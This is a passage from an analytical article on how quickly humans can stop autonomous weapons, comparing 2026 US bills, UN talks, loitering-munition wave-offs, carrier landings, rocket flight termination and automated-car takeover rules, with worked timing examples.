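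Officials could also read the words more strictly and decide for themselves what suits a weapon of this kind, whatever its maker chose. A drone that circles for hours with a good radio link would then need some way for an operator to call it off. The director of operational test and evaluation would have a say in this. Before a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision is fielded, the bill requires the director to certify that it allows for "ultimate human responsibility". But the definition of that phrase repeats the design qualifier. It also refers to the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, and the "or" might mean that an operator who can only watch is enough.

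The bill does not explain the qualifiers, but two of its other clauses suggest reasons for them. Its last section protects weapons that intercept incoming threats, as long as their operation still includes human supervision. Such weapons may have only seconds to fire, and an absolute duty to allow a stop could rule some of them out. Another clause concerns weapons that an enemy has jammed or spoofed. An abort command cannot reach a munition over a jammed link, so an enemy could make the munition unlawful under an absolute duty by switching on a jammer.

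Both are good reasons for exceptions, but the qualifiers apply equally to a slow weapon with a working link. A bill could instead set a default abort time and require a written justification for each weapon that cannot meet it.

Testing standards could still add numbers later. The bill gives the test director 18 months to publish them, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". The time a trained crew needs to stop a wrong engagement would be an obvious benchmark.

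### Designated limits, lost links and enough time

Schiff's bill requires weapons to complete engagements within a "designated timeframe", in a designated area and against designated targets. A weapon that can't do so must terminate the engagement until an operator and a commander have evaluated the problem. Someone has to designate these limits, so a tester doesn't have to guess what the commander intended. The clause sets no deadline for terminating, but the weapon has to terminate before it strikes, so a munition that hits its target after its authorisation ends has failed, whatever the value of d.

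In 2023, the Pentagon dropped from its directive a ban on semi-autonomous weapons choosing new targets when communications degrade or fail. Schiff's clause on lost links restores that ban and extends it to autonomous weapons. The clause can be tested once "degraded" is given a numerical threshold, such as the share of messages lost. The ban would severely restrict drones, because one reason to make them autonomous is to let them keep fighting when an enemy jams them. A jammed drone could finish attacking a target that an operator had already chosen but could not look for another.

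Of the four, only this bill addresses the length of the abort window, and it does so in one sentence. Under that sentence, testing "may" examine how operators respond, to make sure they have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject the system's suggestions. Because the word is "may", a test programme that never measures an operator also complies. The sentence would be a pass/fail rule if it used "shall" and set the share of operators who must finish in time. In the airfield engagement, the operator needed 10 seconds but had only 9 before it was too late to press the button. The battery would fail such a rule if most trained operators were as slow.

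An exemption for urgent defence comes even closer to the window margin calculation. It applies where the time between detecting a threat and having to intercept it is too short for a person to authorise each engagement. A tester can measure both the time available and the time a person needs, but a shortfall exempts the weapon from the design duties instead of counting against it. A confusing screen that doubles the operator's thinking time would therefore make it easier for the weapon to qualify for the exemption.

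The exemption also waives the duty to allow a veto on the basis of how long an approval takes. An operator facing twenty incoming rockets may not have time to approve twenty interceptions, but could still stop all the interceptions with one button press after learning that the radar had failed.

The Schiff bill also exempts a system only if death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable consequence and the system is used exclusively against incoming munitions such as rockets and missiles. The airfield battery would fail the second condition because it shoots at aircraft. However, the exemption as printed also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate item, which could mean defences against drones or the drones themselves. The testing duties still apply to exempt weapons.

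This bill also has the harshest penalty. If the Secretary cannot attest that a system already in use complies, the department must stop using it immediately.

### An override until the weapon is reliable enough

According to the sponsors' two-page summary of the Coons and Reed bill, the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), weapons must keep a manual override until they reach "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". The bill itself sets a different standard. A weapon that no operator continuously monitors can be exempted from the bill's requirements if the Secretary finds it "safer and more reliable" than alternatives under continuous human supervision. The Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them can block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

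Neither document gives a number, but a tester could supply one. Suppose a supervised battery wrongly engages one aircraft in every 1,000 simulated engagements. To show with 95 percent confidence that an unsupervised one does better, the tester would need about 3,000 independent random runs with no wrong engagements. If the supervised battery's error rate were one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 such runs, which only a simulator could provide.

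The exception removes both the duty to watch the weapon and the duty to keep any means of deactivating it. The sponsors have a case, since a weapon that makes fewer mistakes may save lives even if nobody can stop it, and an operator can also abort wrongly. But a very reliable weapon could still be safer with a stop button than without one, unless an enemy could use the button's radio link to switch the weapon off.

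The bill also defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive does not define, by sorting weapons into two levels. A weapon is at level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The levels classify danger but do not specify what an operator must be able to do or how quickly. According to the sponsors' summary, the system scales oversight to risk, but the bill attaches no additional duty to a level 2 weapon.

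This bill changes the wording of the 2023 directive's terminate-or-ask rule in a way that weakens it. The directive requires a weapon to stop or ask if it is *unable* to finish within its limits, an event that would appear in a trace of the weapon's behavior. The bill instead applies the duty if the weapon is *not designed* to finish within them. Officials check compliance with the clause against the design before development begins, so a munition with a suitable design could overrun its time limit in a trial and still comply.

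Operator-supervised interceptors also get a broad exemption. The directive exempts them from senior review but still requires testing. The Coons-Reed bill exempts them from both senior review and its requirement for a means of deactivation. Its testing section does not cover them either, because it applies only to systems subject to the policy from which they are exempt. The airfield battery would probably fall outside all three of the bill's requirements.

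### Naming the person who can stop it

Beyer's bill would instead require the Secretary to establish procedures to identify each person responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. It does not require a mechanism that lets this person carry out those tasks, so the airfield operator could be named as responsible and still have a margin of −1 second. The bill also exempts missile defence entirely.

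For five years, operators would also have to verify each target with a second source or with data not generated solely by AI. This check might well have saved the helicopter, whose crew had announced its flight. But the check takes time, and if it adds 5 seconds to the human's 10 while the launch stays at second 16, the margin falls from −1 to −6 seconds. The check needs either a longer window or a rule that the weapon waits for its result.

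The Secretary would then report to Congress on how far the procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force, but nobody would have to report how often an operator tried to stop an attack and was too late.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, requires designated decision-makers with documented authority and the "practical ability" to override or terminate a system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). "Practical" may be the most useful adjective in these texts. An operator who needs 10 seconds to abort but has only 9 has authority but no practical ability. On that reading, the window margin must be positive, although officials would still have to decide for which operators and under what conditions.

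### The defence authorisation act

The annual defence policy act is the bill most likely to make any of this law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The committee's chairman reported it to the full Senate on 15 June as S. 4784, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House version separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Congress was still weighing additions to the act on 3 December 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

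The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's text as largely the Coons-Reed bill with substantial parts of Kelly's. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include methods for "intervention or termination" and have fail-safes for manual control. These requirements closely follow Kelly's design requirements, and if the committee also kept his qualifiers, a weapon without an abort window could comply with the act in the same way. The association's account mentions no time limit.

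The committee's text would make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for showing that these weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. Realistic abort trials need crews, ranges and repeated runs, so the cut could matter as much as the wording of the committee's text.

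### Records that could supply the traces

Testers can get traces from simulations and trials, but only records of real use show how quickly operators act in practice. The bills by Kelly and Schiff both require records of target selection data, decision logic and "human operator actions", in enough detail for a review after an engagement. The committee's text also requires records of target selection.

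None of the three items is explicitly a time. A reviewer would also need to know when the abort command arrived, when the launcher became safe and how long the alert stayed on the screen, none of which is an operator action. The clocks must also agree. The airfield battery missed by one second. If the launcher's clock ran two seconds behind the operator's console, the combined record would put the launch at second 14, the same moment as the button press, instead of second 16.

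Kelly's incident repository could be even more valuable, because it would collect near misses and cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Every time an operator stopped such an attack, there would be a report with time stamps that could show how close the abort came to failing. The committee's text also includes near misses, but Schiff's repository covers incidents, failures and unintended behaviour and does not mention near misses.

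These reports could improve the operator model, which otherwise rests on exercises in which people expect something to happen. But a repository of incidents is a biased sample, because it would include the helicopter and omit the many uneventful engagements. An analyst who relied on it alone would probably overestimate operators' usual delays. Kelly's bill requires the Secretary to follow the model of aviation safety reporting where practicable, and it separately lets operators report an inadequate interface without fear of reprisal. An operator could therefore report, before anyone is harmed, that alerts come too late.

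### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for international rules that ensure effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. It does not specify how many seconds count as "timely". A treaty could leave it to each state to set and test a time limit for each weapon.

Governments have discussed such rules for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, negotiators in Geneva worked on a text for the convention's review conference. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours. They reportedly deleted the requirement that operation of these weapons be "predictable and reliable". If the account is right, the text lost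 a requirement that testers could have used, because repeated runs can show whether an abort takes about the same time each time and how often it fails. Three months earlier, the White House had demanded that the United States' own military AI be reliable.

The conference met from 16 to 20 November. According to Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, what it considered could become the basis of a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that the talks ran into overtime on the last day, that Russia was among the countries holding them up, and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Foulkes (2026) reported the next day, in *Killer robots*, that the talks had ended without binding rules. They therefore created no treaty duty to stop a weapon, with or without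 a deadline.

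## Loitering munitions: no strike after a wave-off

The bills and treaty talks of 2026 set no deadline for stopping an attack, but some manufacturers already sell loitering munitions that an operator can call off in mid-dive. These weapons circle over an area before they dive at a target and explode. AeroVironment, the American manufacturer of the Switchblade munitions, calls the feature a "wave-off". The term comes from aircraft carriers, where it means an order to abort a landing, and the US Navy has decades of experience with how late that order can come.

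### A term from carrier landings

A landing signal officer stands beside a carrier's deck and watches each aircraft approach. If the landing looks unsafe, the officer orders a wave-off, and the pilot goes to full power and climbs away. The U.S. Navy's *Ships Brief*, a training text, makes the order mandatory. It also lists reasons unrelated to the pilot, such as a pitching deck or people in the landing area.

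The wave-off order has to come while the aircraft can still climb. In *Review of the Carrier Approach Criteria for Carrier-Based Aircraft*, Rudowsky, Cook and colleagues (2002) quote an earlier report's description of a late wave-off as "extremely demanding on airplane performance", because the aircraft is descending close to the ship. Jets made late wave-offs harder because early jet engines responded more slowly than the large piston engines of the Second World War, and swept wings raised approach speeds, which left pilots less time.

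The Navy set numerical design criteria for the problem. One, in a 1965 report, was that the A-6 attack aircraft reach an acceleration of 5 feet per second squared within 2.5 seconds of the pilot moving the throttle. In 1988, the Navy tested a carrier version of the British Hawk trainer and found faults with its wave-offs, among other things. It accepted the trainer only after extensive changes, including a quicker engine response. A slow abort can therefore delay the acceptance of a military aircraft, at least when the pilot is in danger.

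According to a U.S. Navy manual, a radar sends a wave-off during an automatic landing if the aircraft strays outside set boundaries between 12.5 and 1.5 seconds before touchdown. The Navy's air training command, CNATRA (2003), tells landing signal officers to signal a wave-off with lights and voice together, because pilots then react faster. Students get one test wave-off in each session of practice landings ashore.

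### What the manufacturers claim

Operators of the Switchblade 600 can abort "at any time" and then attack the same target or another one, according to the manufacturer's announcement in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). In AIN's *AeroVironment Seeks To Grow Switchblade Missile Business* (2015), a company spokesman said that an operator of an earlier Switchblade who saw a civilian in danger could disengage the munition even after it had begun homing on its target. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* words the claim a little more carefully, saying that operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact".

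Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) advertises the same ability in its *HAROP Brochure* (2025), which describes a munition that a person supervises remotely and can abort. The Harop's predecessor, the Harpy, attacks radars without a person in the loop (The Aviationist, *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions*, 2022). The later Mini Harpy can also home on radars, but IAI says its operators can stop an attack "at any stage" (Janes, *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*).

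These are all sales claims, and "at any time" can't be literally true. AeroVironment's *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, a patent on switching out of an attack dive, puts the last chance to escape at about two to three seconds before impact. AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* gives the Switchblade 600 a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, at which it would cover roughly 100 to 150 metres in that time. A patent describes possible designs, so the munitions in service may do better or worse.

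The limit follows from geometry. Suppose a munition flies at 50 metres per second and can turn with twice the acceleration of gravity. It then loses about 37 metres of height while pulling out of a 45-degree dive, a height it would have descended in about one second had it continued the dive. Pulling out of a vertical dive takes about 127 metres, or 2.5 seconds of continued descent. The control surfaces also need a moment to take effect. A guided bomb usually has too little energy to climb away, so it has to come down somewhere near its target.

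*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions and concludes that manufacturers present most of them as having an abort or wave-off function. It warns that human control over specific targeting decisions may still be "more nominal than meaningful", and that there is too little public information to establish how good that control is. Test results showing the latest abort order that worked at each speed and dive angle would supply some of the missing information.

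Armed forces have long called off air attacks by radio. In close air support, where aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, a controller clears the pilot to attack with the words "cleared hot" and stops the attack by saying "abort" three times. The pilot can use judgment if the order is unclear, but the words take about a second to say and the pilot then has to react. After the bomb has dropped, the call is useless unless the crew can still steer the weapon elsewhere. A loitering munition is always in flight when an operator waves it off, and US doctrine for close air support also addresses aborts after launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a discussion of "post launch abort considerations" to *Joint Publication 3-09.3* when they revised the 2009 edition.

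### Turning the promise into a rule

A first version of the rule is short:

always (wave-off → never release afterwards)

Nearly every word of it needs repair before a tester can apply it to a munition like the Switchblade.

The clock could start when the operator sends the order or when the munition receives it. Starting at receipt is fairer to the manufacturer, who has no control over an enemy's jammer. But it leaves the same gap as the abort rule for Directive 3000.09, because a munition can't break the rule if the order never arrives. The clock should therefore start when the operator sends the order. Engineers can keep a second rule that starts at receipt, to find out whether a failure was in the link or in the munition.

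After a wave-off, the rule should forbid a *strike*, meaning a detonation or an impact. A rule against release would work for a bomber, which drops its bomb at a definite moment, but a loitering munition is itself the bomb and has already been launched. The start of the dive is also the wrong event to test, because AeroVironment's patent describes operators who begin a dive only to get a closer look and then break it off. A rule against detonation alone would pass a munition that disarmed its warhead and flew into a bus, even though a Switchblade 600 weighs 15 kilograms and could hit at 185 kilometres per hour. The rule also needs an exception for munitions that cannot land and must come down when their batteries run out. Somebody should choose a disposal area in advance, and a crash there should not count as a strike.

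The rule must also allow a delay, d, for the link and the pull-up, so that a strike within d seconds of the order is not a violation. The tester should make d no longer than the pull-up and a specified link delay require. Homing can last from 2 to 30 seconds in the patent, so if d were 30, a munition that ignored every order during its dive would pass every test. Pulling out of a steep dive takes longer than pulling out of a shallow one, and the Switchblade catalogue lists three attack angles, so d will probably need more than one value.

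Banning every strike after a wave-off would rule out the second attack that manufacturers advertise. After a wave-off, the U.S. Navy requires a carrier pilot to re-enter the landing pattern and make a new approach. A munition could similarly need a new authorisation for its next attack, and permission to hit a second truck should not renew permission to hit the first. The authorisation also has to be newer than the wave-off. Suppose an operator sends "attack" and half a second later "wave-off", and a weak link delivers the two messages in reverse order. Software that acts on the last message to arrive will attack. To prevent this, each message needs a time stamp or a serial number.

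A person should give the new authorisation. In AeroVironment's patent, the munition can also break off an attack by itself when its camera image changes, for example because something has moved into view. Even if the image changes back, a person should decide whether to resume the attack.

Finally, an attack may involve more than one munition. For example, two munitions are diving at the same truck, the second as a backup, when a bus pulls up. The operator waves off the first, and the second destroys both vehicles. Under a rule about single munitions, this is not a violation because nobody waved off the second one. Applying every order to the whole group would go too far, because an operator may call off a munition only because its camera has fogged up. Each order therefore needs a scope, which can be one munition, all munitions attacking a given target, or all munitions. When the operator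 has no time to choose, the widest scope protects bystanders best, and the operator can reauthorise the other attacks afterwards. For a group order, d has to allow for the slowest link in the group.

With these repairs, the rule looks backwards from the strike:

always (munition strikes → for every wave-off that covers it and is more than d seconds old, a person has since authorised this attack)

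Whenever a munition explodes or hits something outside the disposal area, the tester searches the log for earlier wave-offs that covered that munition. If an operator sent such a wave-off more than d seconds before the strike, and the log contains no later authorisation of this attack by a person, the run is a counterexample.

### The last useful moment in a six-second dive

In an invented example, a munition dives steeply at a parked truck at 50 metres per second. It starts 300 metres away and would hit the truck at second 6. The video takes 0.5 seconds to reach the operator's screen, and an order takes 0.5 seconds to travel back. The munition needs 2.5 seconds to pull out. For the operator, the example uses 1.5 seconds, the top of the range in AeroVironment's patent. Working backwards from the impact gives the latest time for each step:

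| Latest moment | Distance from the truck | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Second 1 | 250 m | A bus stops beside the truck |
| Second 1.5 | 225 m | The bus appears on the screen |
| Second 3 | 150 m | The operator presses the wave-off button |
| Second 3.5 | 125 m | The munition receives the order and starts to pull up |
| Second 6 | 0 m | The munition would hit the truck |

The order must come by second 3 to prevent the strike, and d, the sum of the link delay and the pull-up time, is 3 seconds. If the operator presses the button at second 2.9 and the munition still hits the truck 3.1 seconds later, the run breaks the rule. If the operator presses it at second 3.2, the strike comes 2.8 seconds later and the run passes, although the people on the bus die in both cases.

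The point of no return is second 3.5, when the pull-up has to begin. The response budget must exclude the pull-up because it comes after that point. The budget is 2 seconds, with 1.5 for the operator and 0.5 for the link. The abort window runs from second 1.5, when the bus appears on the screen, to second 3.5. The window is also 2 seconds long, so the window margin is zero.

The operator cannot save a bus that arrives during the last five seconds of the dive. That five-second period stays the same however long the dive lasts, so a 30-second approach at the same speed and final angle would leave 25 seconds in which the operator could still respond to something new. However, a longer approach may also give the people in the truck more time to notice the munition and drive off.

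Small changes to the link matter a great deal. If a relay station or a weak signal raises the delay to one second in each direction, the bus has to arrive by second 0. The operator then cannot respond in time to anything that happens after the dive begins, though the button can still stop a munition diving at the wrong truck. The 1.5 seconds is also optimistic. It might suit an operator watching a single screen who already knows what would justify stopping, but the operator at the airfield needed ten seconds to make sense of an unexpected helicopter.

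### When the order and the strike cross

A wave-off can arrive while the weapon is already firing. AeroVironment's patent includes versions that eject their payload near the target, so these again have a separate moment of release. If the software checks for a wave-off, finds none and signals the ejector, a wave-off that arrives a hundredth of a second after the check has no effect. Engineers can shrink this gap by making the check the last step before the signal, but they can't remove it because the ejector takes time to work. Such a strike doesn't violate the rule because it comes within d seconds of the wave-off.

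The console should at least show separately whether the munition has received the wave-off order and whether it has turned away. Otherwise, an operator who sees "wave-off received" may believe that the attack has stopped and fail to warn anyone nearby.

A second kind of race is more dangerous because it can lose an order that arrived in plenty of time. Suppose that when the munition switches from circling to diving, its software takes 5 milliseconds to clear old commands from memory. A wave-off that arrives during those 5 milliseconds is lost, and the munition strikes almost six seconds later. This breaks the rule, but a test reveals it only if an order arrives in that gap. If each run sends one order at a random moment in the six-second dive, about 1 run in 1,200 will reveal the fault. A thousand runs have a 43 percent chance of missing it.

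An optimiser is not much better at finding the gap. An order that arrives just before or after the gap works, so the scores of nearby runs show no sign of the fault. A tester who knows how the software is built can do better by sending orders at one-millisecond intervals around every change of mode.

### When the link is gone

Someone has to decide in advance what the munition will do if the link fails during the dive. In AeroVironment's patent, the software can keep the munition in its current mode or switch it to another, and a munition already homing can finish the attack without further input. If the operator in the example presses the button at second 2 and a jammer blocks the order, a munition set to finish the attack hits the truck at second 6 and breaks the rule.

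The main argument for aborting by default when the link fails is that the operator has usually lost the video feed as well as the ability to abort, so nobody knows whether, for example, a bus has arrived at the target. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers a drone that normally identifies targets by combining its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its own sensors and software, the grounds for an attack may be too weak, and it may have to withdraw. The Navy's automatic landing system has a similar default. Its autopilot disconnects if the data link brings no update for two seconds, and the pilot in the cockpit takes over, whereas a munition has nobody on board to do so.

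The argument for continuing is that aborting by default would let an enemy with a jammer beside every tank turn away every munition that needs a link. Calling off an attack on a gun that is shelling a town can also lead to more deaths. In addition, a person did choose the target, and nobody can recall an artillery shell either. Devitt notes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people regarded harm from a change in circumstances after launch as terrible but not immoral, provided that those who fired had acted on the best knowledge they had.

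The comparison with a shell is imperfect, though, because commanders know that a shell can't be recalled and choose its targets accordingly. They may approve a loitering munition for use near civilians because an operator can wave it off. If jamming can block the wave-off, they have approved the attack on a false assumption.

US law may not settle the matter, since even Senator Schiff's clause on lost links would let the munition in the example finish its dive at the truck. Manufacturers are improving what munitions can do without a link. In October 2025, AeroVironment advertised new Switchblades with a wave-off and with onboard software that tracks people and vehicles in "comms-degraded" environments. A munition needs such tracking to finish an attack alone, although the company's announcement is not evidence that any munition has done so in combat. IAI's brochure for the Harop advertises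 immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, which helps the munition find its way but doesn't help an abort order reach it.

Aborting by default also has a timing problem. Radio links often drop a few messages, so the software has to wait before it treats the link as lost. Suppose it waits two seconds, like the Navy's landing system. If the link fails at second 1 of the six-second dive, the munition begins to pull up at second 3, with half a second to spare. If the link fails at second 2, the munition reacts at second 4, too late to avoid the truck. A jammer near the truck would probably be most effective late in the dive, when the munition is closest to it. Waiting only half a second would protect against failures up to second 3, but more attacks would be called off because of harmless dropouts.

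A reasonable compromise would be to abort by default and make continuing a separate permission, which the operator gives for one target before the dive, while the picture is still good. The rule for a lost link, with s as the waiting time, would then be:

always (diving, no valid message for s seconds, no permission to finish alone, pull-up still possible → munition turns away)

A munition with the permission would still break the no-strike rule whenever an operator sent a wave-off over a jammed link. Officials would do better to count these cases as violations and report how many there were than to exempt them from the rule. Commanders would then know how often the wave-off fails under jamming before they rely on it near civilians.

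## Rocket launches and automated cars: rules that put a number on human delay

Weapon policy does not specify how long stopping an attack may take, but regulators of rocket launches and automated cars have dealt with a similar problem for years. In the United States, a company that relies on a safety officer to destroy a straying rocket must calculate how many seconds that takes, including the officer's thinking time. Under a UN regulation, the driver of an automated car normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop on its own.

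### Where to draw the line for destroying a rocket

A rocket that veers off course could come down on a town with much of its fuel still on board. Many rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which breaks up the vehicle or shuts off its engines. Traditionally, a flight safety officer on the ground watches tracking displays and, if the rocket breaks a flight rule, sends a radio command to its receiver.

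Many flight rules use the *instantaneous impact point*, the place where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped at that moment. This point moves across the map while the engines burn. A typical rule requires the officer to end the flight if the point crosses a line on the map. The point keeps moving while computers process the tracking data, the officer decides and the command travels to the rocket, so the line has to lie some distance short of the people it protects.

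The former US rule, section 417.221 of the federal aviation and space regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), required an analysis of the delay between the violation of a flight rule and the moment when the system could end the flight. The analysis had to give the mean and distribution of this delay. It had to include the officer's "decision and reaction time", how much that time varies, and the delays in the tracking, data processing, display, command and termination equipment. The lines on the map then had to allow for all of these delays.

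In an invented example, a rocket has turned toward a coastal town, and its impact point is moving toward the beach at 1 kilometre per second. Tracking and display take 0.5 seconds, the officer takes 2 seconds, and the command and the engine shutdown take another 0.5 seconds:

1 km per second × 3 seconds = 3 km

The line must be at least 3 kilometres offshore, plus some room for scattered debris. If the officer takes 4 seconds instead of 2, the total delay is 5 seconds and the impact point ends up 2 kilometres inland. The distribution of delays matters because a line based on the mean would fail whenever the officer was slower than average. Moving the line farther out prevents this but may lead to the destruction of rockets that could have recovered.

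### What the current launch rule requires

The rule's successor, Part 450, gives companies more freedom in how they meet the safety criteria. It replaced several prescriptive sections on flight abort rules with one section of performance requirements (Larson, Ricketson and Wilde, 2021, *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*). Companies also no longer need a flight safety system for every mission. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, an operator can instead show that a failure without one would cause few enough expected casualties, or that the vehicle is reliable enough.

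Operators who rely on flight abort must account for the delay and its uncertainty. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes one accepted way to do this. The analyst diagrams every step from the broken rule to the end of the flight and times each one to a tenth of a second or better. The measured delay ends when the abort physically takes effect, for example when net thrust reaches zero.

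When a person is in the loop, the human delay is usually the largest delay and is very uncertain. The agency wants it measured in studies of safety officers responding to simulated malfunctions, with noisy data and different kinds of failure. The delay runs from when the displays show a violation until the officer starts the abort. It depends on training and on how many sources the officer has to check, and it tends to be longer if the rocket looked normal before it failed. An operator supervising a weapon that is nearly always right would probably also be slower to react when it is wrong, so a test in which every engagement is wrong would understate the delay.

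Some officers train to act before the rocket reaches a line, which can make their effective delay negative. Many launches with a human officer also have a rule for ending an "obviously erratic" flight. The FAA accepts that such rules can help but does not let operators rely on them in a safety analysis, because it is unclear when a flight becomes obviously erratic. To count in the analysis, a similar rule has to use something measurable, such as how fast the rocket is rotating. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also imprecise, and the FAA's approach suggests letting officers keep using judgment without making the safety case depend on it.

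To place the lines, analysts simulate failures that turn the rocket off course as fast as physically possible. Near populated areas, they start a new simulated failure at intervals of a second or less, and for each one they find the last moment at which debris would still miss people. A line should lie inside that limit. It should also lie outside the region a rocket can reach within a few seconds of failing (the guidance suggests 5), so that a brief problem does not end a useful mission. Sometimes no single line can meet both requirements, and the operator has to combine several kinds of limit. This resembles the search for counterexamples, except that the analysts work through failures at regular intervals instead of letting an optimiser choose them.

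The analysis must also include cases in which the termination system fails. If the system works 99.9 percent of the time, the remaining 0.1 percent counts toward the risk to the public. A weapon's abort test could likewise report the failure rate next to the abort time, since a two-second abort that fails once in 20 attempts is a weaker safeguard than one that fails once in 10,000.

### Why machines took over the stopping

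Part 450 allows a person on the ground, a pilot, an automated ground system or a computer on the rocket to carry out the flight abort rules. SpaceX has used an onboard system on its Falcon 9 since 2017, and other companies have adopted similar systems.

One advantage of an autonomous system is consistent timing. The FAA gives a typical uncertainty of 0.1 seconds (one standard deviation) in the system's total delay. If the impact point is moving at 1 kilometre per second, this corresponds to 100 metres, while an uncertainty of 1 second in an officer's response corresponds to a kilometre. The line can therefore lie closer to the coast without adding risk. An onboard computer also doesn't need a radio command from the ground, so a launch needs fewer staff and transmitters.

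People still write the rules before launch, much as commanders set limits before they activate a weapon. However, the rocket's automatic system stops something dangerous, while the airfield battery's automation starts it. Engineers could automate some stopping in weapons too, for example by making the battery hold fire when an aircraft's position matches its announced flight plan. This would have saved the helicopter without using any of the operator's 12 seconds. But while position and speed are usually enough to tell whether a rocket is heading for a town, they are often not enough to tell whether an aircraft is hostile.

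If the onboard computer loses all tracking data, a timer starts, and the system ends the flight when the timer reaches zero. Analysts set the timer's duration beforehand, usually according to how far into the flight the loss occurs. During normal flight it should be long enough to ignore ordinary dropouts, but a rocket already outside any useful trajectory gets no extra time. The timer must also run out before the rocket could reach a place where it would endanger people. A munition that loses its link in a dive needs a similar timer, with far fewer seconds available.

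### Ten seconds to take over a car

Automated lane keeping lets a car steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving such cars at speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour. They can drive themselves only on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver may look away from the road but must be available to take over.

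When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. The 2023 text sets out what follows:

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ask the driver to take over, suspend other activities on its built-in displays and keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the request |
| From 10 seconds | It may begin its own stopping manoeuvre if the driver hasn't taken over |
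| End of the manoeuvre | Come to a standstill, with hazard lights on |

The car can begin stopping immediately if it has a severe failure, such as a loss of power, but the manufacturer must declare in advance which failures qualify. This is stricter than an exception that lets someone decide after the event that waiting was impracticable.

The length of the warning also depends on what lies ahead. If it is known in advance that the car can't drive itself past a motorway exit, the request to take over has to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit. At a constant 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the most the regulation allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres and 9 seconds. The request therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 kilometres per hour, about 201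 metres would be enough.

A sudden obstacle may leave much less time, so the regulation does not rely on the driver to avoid it. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake hard or steer away by itself. The driver handles slower problems, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. A weapon designer could divide the work the same way, but only if the machine's fast response is also the less harmful one, as braking usually is for a car, and launching a missile may not meet that condition.

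### How compliance is tested

Written as a formula, the main time limit looks like this:

always (takeover request, no severe failure, driver does not take over → no stopping manoeuvre for 10 seconds)

This is easy to test because the driver only has to do nothing. The tester starts a clock at the request and checks when the car begins to stop. The test needs no operator model, and it also shows whether the car eventually stops. The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance to an independent technical service through an audit of its safety approach and tests on tracks and public roads. A separate standard from ISO (2024), the international standards body, includes tests of both the stopping manoeuvre and people taking over.

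The ten seconds is a minimum, so the rule is closer to a requirement for a timely alert than to one for a guaranteed abort time. A car that waited 30 seconds before it began to stop would satisfy this formula. Other rules, such as the duty to stop before a planned event, have to limit the wait.

The regulation also sets time limits for checking the driver before a takeover request. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. At least two kinds of sign must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request.

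The airfield battery had no check of this kind, so its 12-second window opened whether or not the operator was watching. A console could detect that nobody was in the chair and switch the battery to a mode that requires approval for each launch. But the operator in the example was present and awake, reading another track, so a blink detector would not have detected the problem.

### How long drivers actually take

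*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people take over from a car's automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, or doing something else that required them to look away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Ten seconds may be less generous than it looks beside that average, because people in an experiment usually expect something to happen, and many of the studies left them only a few seconds to respond.

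The researchers also found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour that began stopping after 10 seconds would have been stationary after about 19 seconds, before the slowest driver took over. That driver might have reacted faster to an escalating alarm, but the design doesn't depend on it because the car stops anyway.

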